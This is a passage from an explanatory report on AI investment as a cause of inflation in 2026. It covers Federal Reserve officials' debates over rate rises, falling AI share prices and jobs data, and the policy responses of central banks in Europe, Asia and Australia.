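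AI was still one of several causes of inflation. Lichtenberg reports that the "vast majority" of officials thought high energy prices were raising inflation, far more than thought AI's effects were spreading. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a vast majority also worried that inflation could persist even if the effects of energy, tariffs and AI all faded. In that case, the problem would be how firms set prices. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said that firms increasingly believed customers could handle price increases of about 3%, and that the Fed needed to break this psychology.

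Other officials blamed AI more directly for inflation. On 19 November Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed said the boom was contributing to "the potential of overheating in the economy", according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*. He thought AI investment was indirectly raising the price of services, which a chip shortage could not easily explain. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also said AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, and that the timing and size of the productivity gains remained uncertain (EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026)).

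Waller and John Williams of the New York Fed both saw AI as inflationary but disagreed about how fast to respond. Waller wanted the committee to consider a half-point rise in December. Williams, who earlier in the year had called AI-driven demand his main inflation concern, saw no need for an unusually large move.

### Can higher rates slow AI spending?

Some economists doubted that the Fed could do much about this kind of inflation. Paul Donovan of UBS, quoted by Lichtenberg, argued that the Fed cannot influence oil prices and has little influence over AI-related demand. To offset them, it would have to push the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates close to recession.

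Suppose AI adds 0.5% of GDP to demand, net of imports, and the Fed wants to keep total demand unchanged. If only housing, cars and small-business investment respond to interest rates, and together they make up 10% of GDP, they have to shrink by 5%. ABC News reported that mortgage rates had already passed 7% in the autumn and that home sales had fallen sharply.

Donovan's argument would have been stronger a few years ago, when the big technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits. By 2026 they were borrowing heavily, and lenders were charging them noticeably more than in the past. In October Warsh said that financial conditions had tightened for some businesses and households since the September rise, and that investors were becoming somewhat more discerning. A quarter of a point barely changes the cost of a server, but a higher policy rate can still slow AI investment if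 it makes lenders question the most speculative projects. It also risks making lenders all become cautious at once.

Voters could slow the boom too. In the November midterm elections, measures restricting data centres passed in 44 places, according to a count Lichtenberg cites. This has mixed effects for the Fed. Fewer building projects mean less demand for electricians, steel and electricity, which lowers inflation. But less computing capacity also keeps AI services expensive for longer and delays any productivity gains.

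### Strong growth, then falling shares

Developments in the autumn helped to test whether AI was driving demand. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios attributed the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by AI. An energy shock alone would normally slow growth while raising inflation, so fast growth with inflation well above target fits strong demand better, although energy may have added to inflation too. Hours worked barely rose, however, so better technology may also have contributed to the growth.

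AI's share of the growth is also uncertain. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put it at roughly 65% over the past three quarters, but said the true figure was "likely somewhat smaller" after subtracting imported equipment. If 60% of the spending went on imports, as in the example of the American data centre, AI's direct share would fall to 26%.

The second development was a fall in AI shares. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers' shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterms would slow data-centre construction. The BIS had warned that a rate rise could set off such a fall, but these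 worries would have existed without a rate rise.

Falling shares should weaken consumption through the wealth effect. If American households lost $5 trillion, the usual estimates imply that demand would fall by $100–250 billion a year, or about 0.3% to 0.8% of GDP. That would remove a good part of the excess demand that worried Fed officials, without a further rise in the policy rate. Most of this effect would take months to appear. Strong growth in the third quarter does not show that consumers kept spending despite their losses, because the quarter ended before shares fell.

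A fall in share prices also would not necessarily stop construction, because technology companies are tied to long contracts. The wealth effect could therefore turn negative while investment kept growing, leaving the Fed with weaker consumer spending and continuing shortages of chips and electricity.

### The last figures before the December meeting

Rogers reports that consumer price inflation in October was higher than economists expected. By mid-November investors saw a quarter-point rate rise in December as almost certain, and a few were betting on half a point.

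However, jobs figures published on 4 December showed that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Saphir (2026), in *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week*, reports that investors still expected a quarter-point rise, to 4–4.25%, but almost ruled out a half-point one. They also reduced the number of rises they expected in 2027 from three to two.

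The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4.0%, because fewer people were working or looking for work. It had averaged about 4.4% in the second half of 2025, and the difference rule in the Fed's July report treats such a fall as a reason to raise the policy rate by about 0.4 points, even in a month when employers cut jobs. The rule has some basis, since an economy with fewer workers can produce less. But if people had stopped looking because firms were not hiring, the lower unemployment rate would be a sign of weakness and the rule would be misleading.

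One month of job losses is poor evidence of AI's effect on employment. Firms could have been replacing workers with AI, reacting to higher interest rates or waiting to see how share prices moved. Seema Shah of Principal Asset Management, quoted by Saphir, warned against inferring a firm trend from a single figure, because the monthly numbers had been volatile.

### The Fed's task forces

To address the measurement problem in the longer term, Warsh set up five task forces, which are due to report by the end of 2026. One studies productivity and jobs, and others cover economic data, inflation measurement and the Fed's balance sheet. At Jackson Hole he said their recommendations would not affect current decisions.

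Warsh had argued for lower rates on the basis of AI before he took office, so without that separation, critics might have suspected that the task force on AI and productivity was a way to justify them. The drawback is that whether a rate of 4% is too high or too low depends on the answers to the questions he gave the group, such as whether and when AI will raise productivity. The Fed has to answer them provisionally at every meeting, with or without a report.

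The productivity group held a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November. Warsh considered several scenarios for AI there but did not mention inflation, although the committee was preparing to raise rates partly because of it. This fit his view that research on AI's long-run effects should be kept separate from the next rate decision.

He has also changed the Fed's calendar to make time for such questions. One of the committee's eight meetings in 2027 will cover only strategy, with no vote on rates planned, and he expects two such meetings in 2028. The other six meetings that year would be about two months apart. More data would arrive between votes, which helps when individual figures are unreliable, but a mistaken rate could also stay in place for longer.

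### Europe

The European Central Bank raised its policy rate in June and again before the Fed's September meeting. According to the September minutes, it cited continuing inflation from the conflict in the Middle East for the second increase. The euro area has had a much smaller AI boom than the United States, and Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was adding only about 0.1 percentage points to inflation in economies such as Europe's. Since the ECB raised rates anyway, the Fed might well have raised its own even without AI.

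In a speech on 10 September, Pablo Hernández de Cos of the BIS said that AI makes economies harder to interpret and warned of new risks to financial stability, Reuters reported. Those risks became the main concern in Britain. In late November the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. The report said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures after the autumn fall and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

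The Bank of England has one committee for interest rates and another for financial stability, and the stability committee issued this warning. It can ask banks to hold more capital or test how they would cope with a crash in AI shares. Such measures make the financial system safer without raising the cost of every mortgage. But they work mainly through banks and have less effect on the investment funds and bond buyers who supply much of the money for AI.

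### Asia and Australia

For countries that sell AI hardware, the main uncertainty is when they will spend what they earn from it. The Bank of Korea, which raised its policy rate to 3% over the summer, expects the windfall from chips to start supporting domestic demand in 2027. The windfall is worth about a fifth of GDP, so if Koreans spent a tenth of it at home in one year, demand would rise by about 2% of GDP.

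Rate rises work slowly, so there is a case for acting before that spending starts. But households with mortgages immediately pay more, while a few companies still hold most of the windfall. If chip prices fell before the companies spent it, the bank would have restrained a boom that never raised consumer spending. The drop in chip makers' shares made that risk harder to dismiss.

Singapore's central bank mainly steers the exchange rate rather than an interest rate. A stronger currency lowers the price of imported fuel and electronics, which helps because much of Singapore's inflation comes from abroad. It also reduces what exporters earn in local currency, but by less if they import most of their parts. If the currency rises by 5%, a Singapore company that sells equipment for $100 and spends $80 of that on imported chips loses about $1 of its margin, because the chips become cheaper too.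 A Taiwanese chip maker with only $20 of imported inputs would lose about $4 from the same rise in its own currency. Taiwan therefore has more to lose from using a strong currency to contain the effects of the boom, although its chip makers can better afford the loss while chip prices are high.

Australia's spending on data centres and related factories has passed 1% of GDP, but much of the equipment is imported. If imports make up 60% of the cost, as in the American example, the spending adds about 0.4% of GDP to local demand, concentrated among builders, electricians and energy suppliers. Australia has no large chip industry to earn more when hardware prices rise, so its central bank mainly has to judge whether shortages in a few trades will spread to pay and prices elsewhere.
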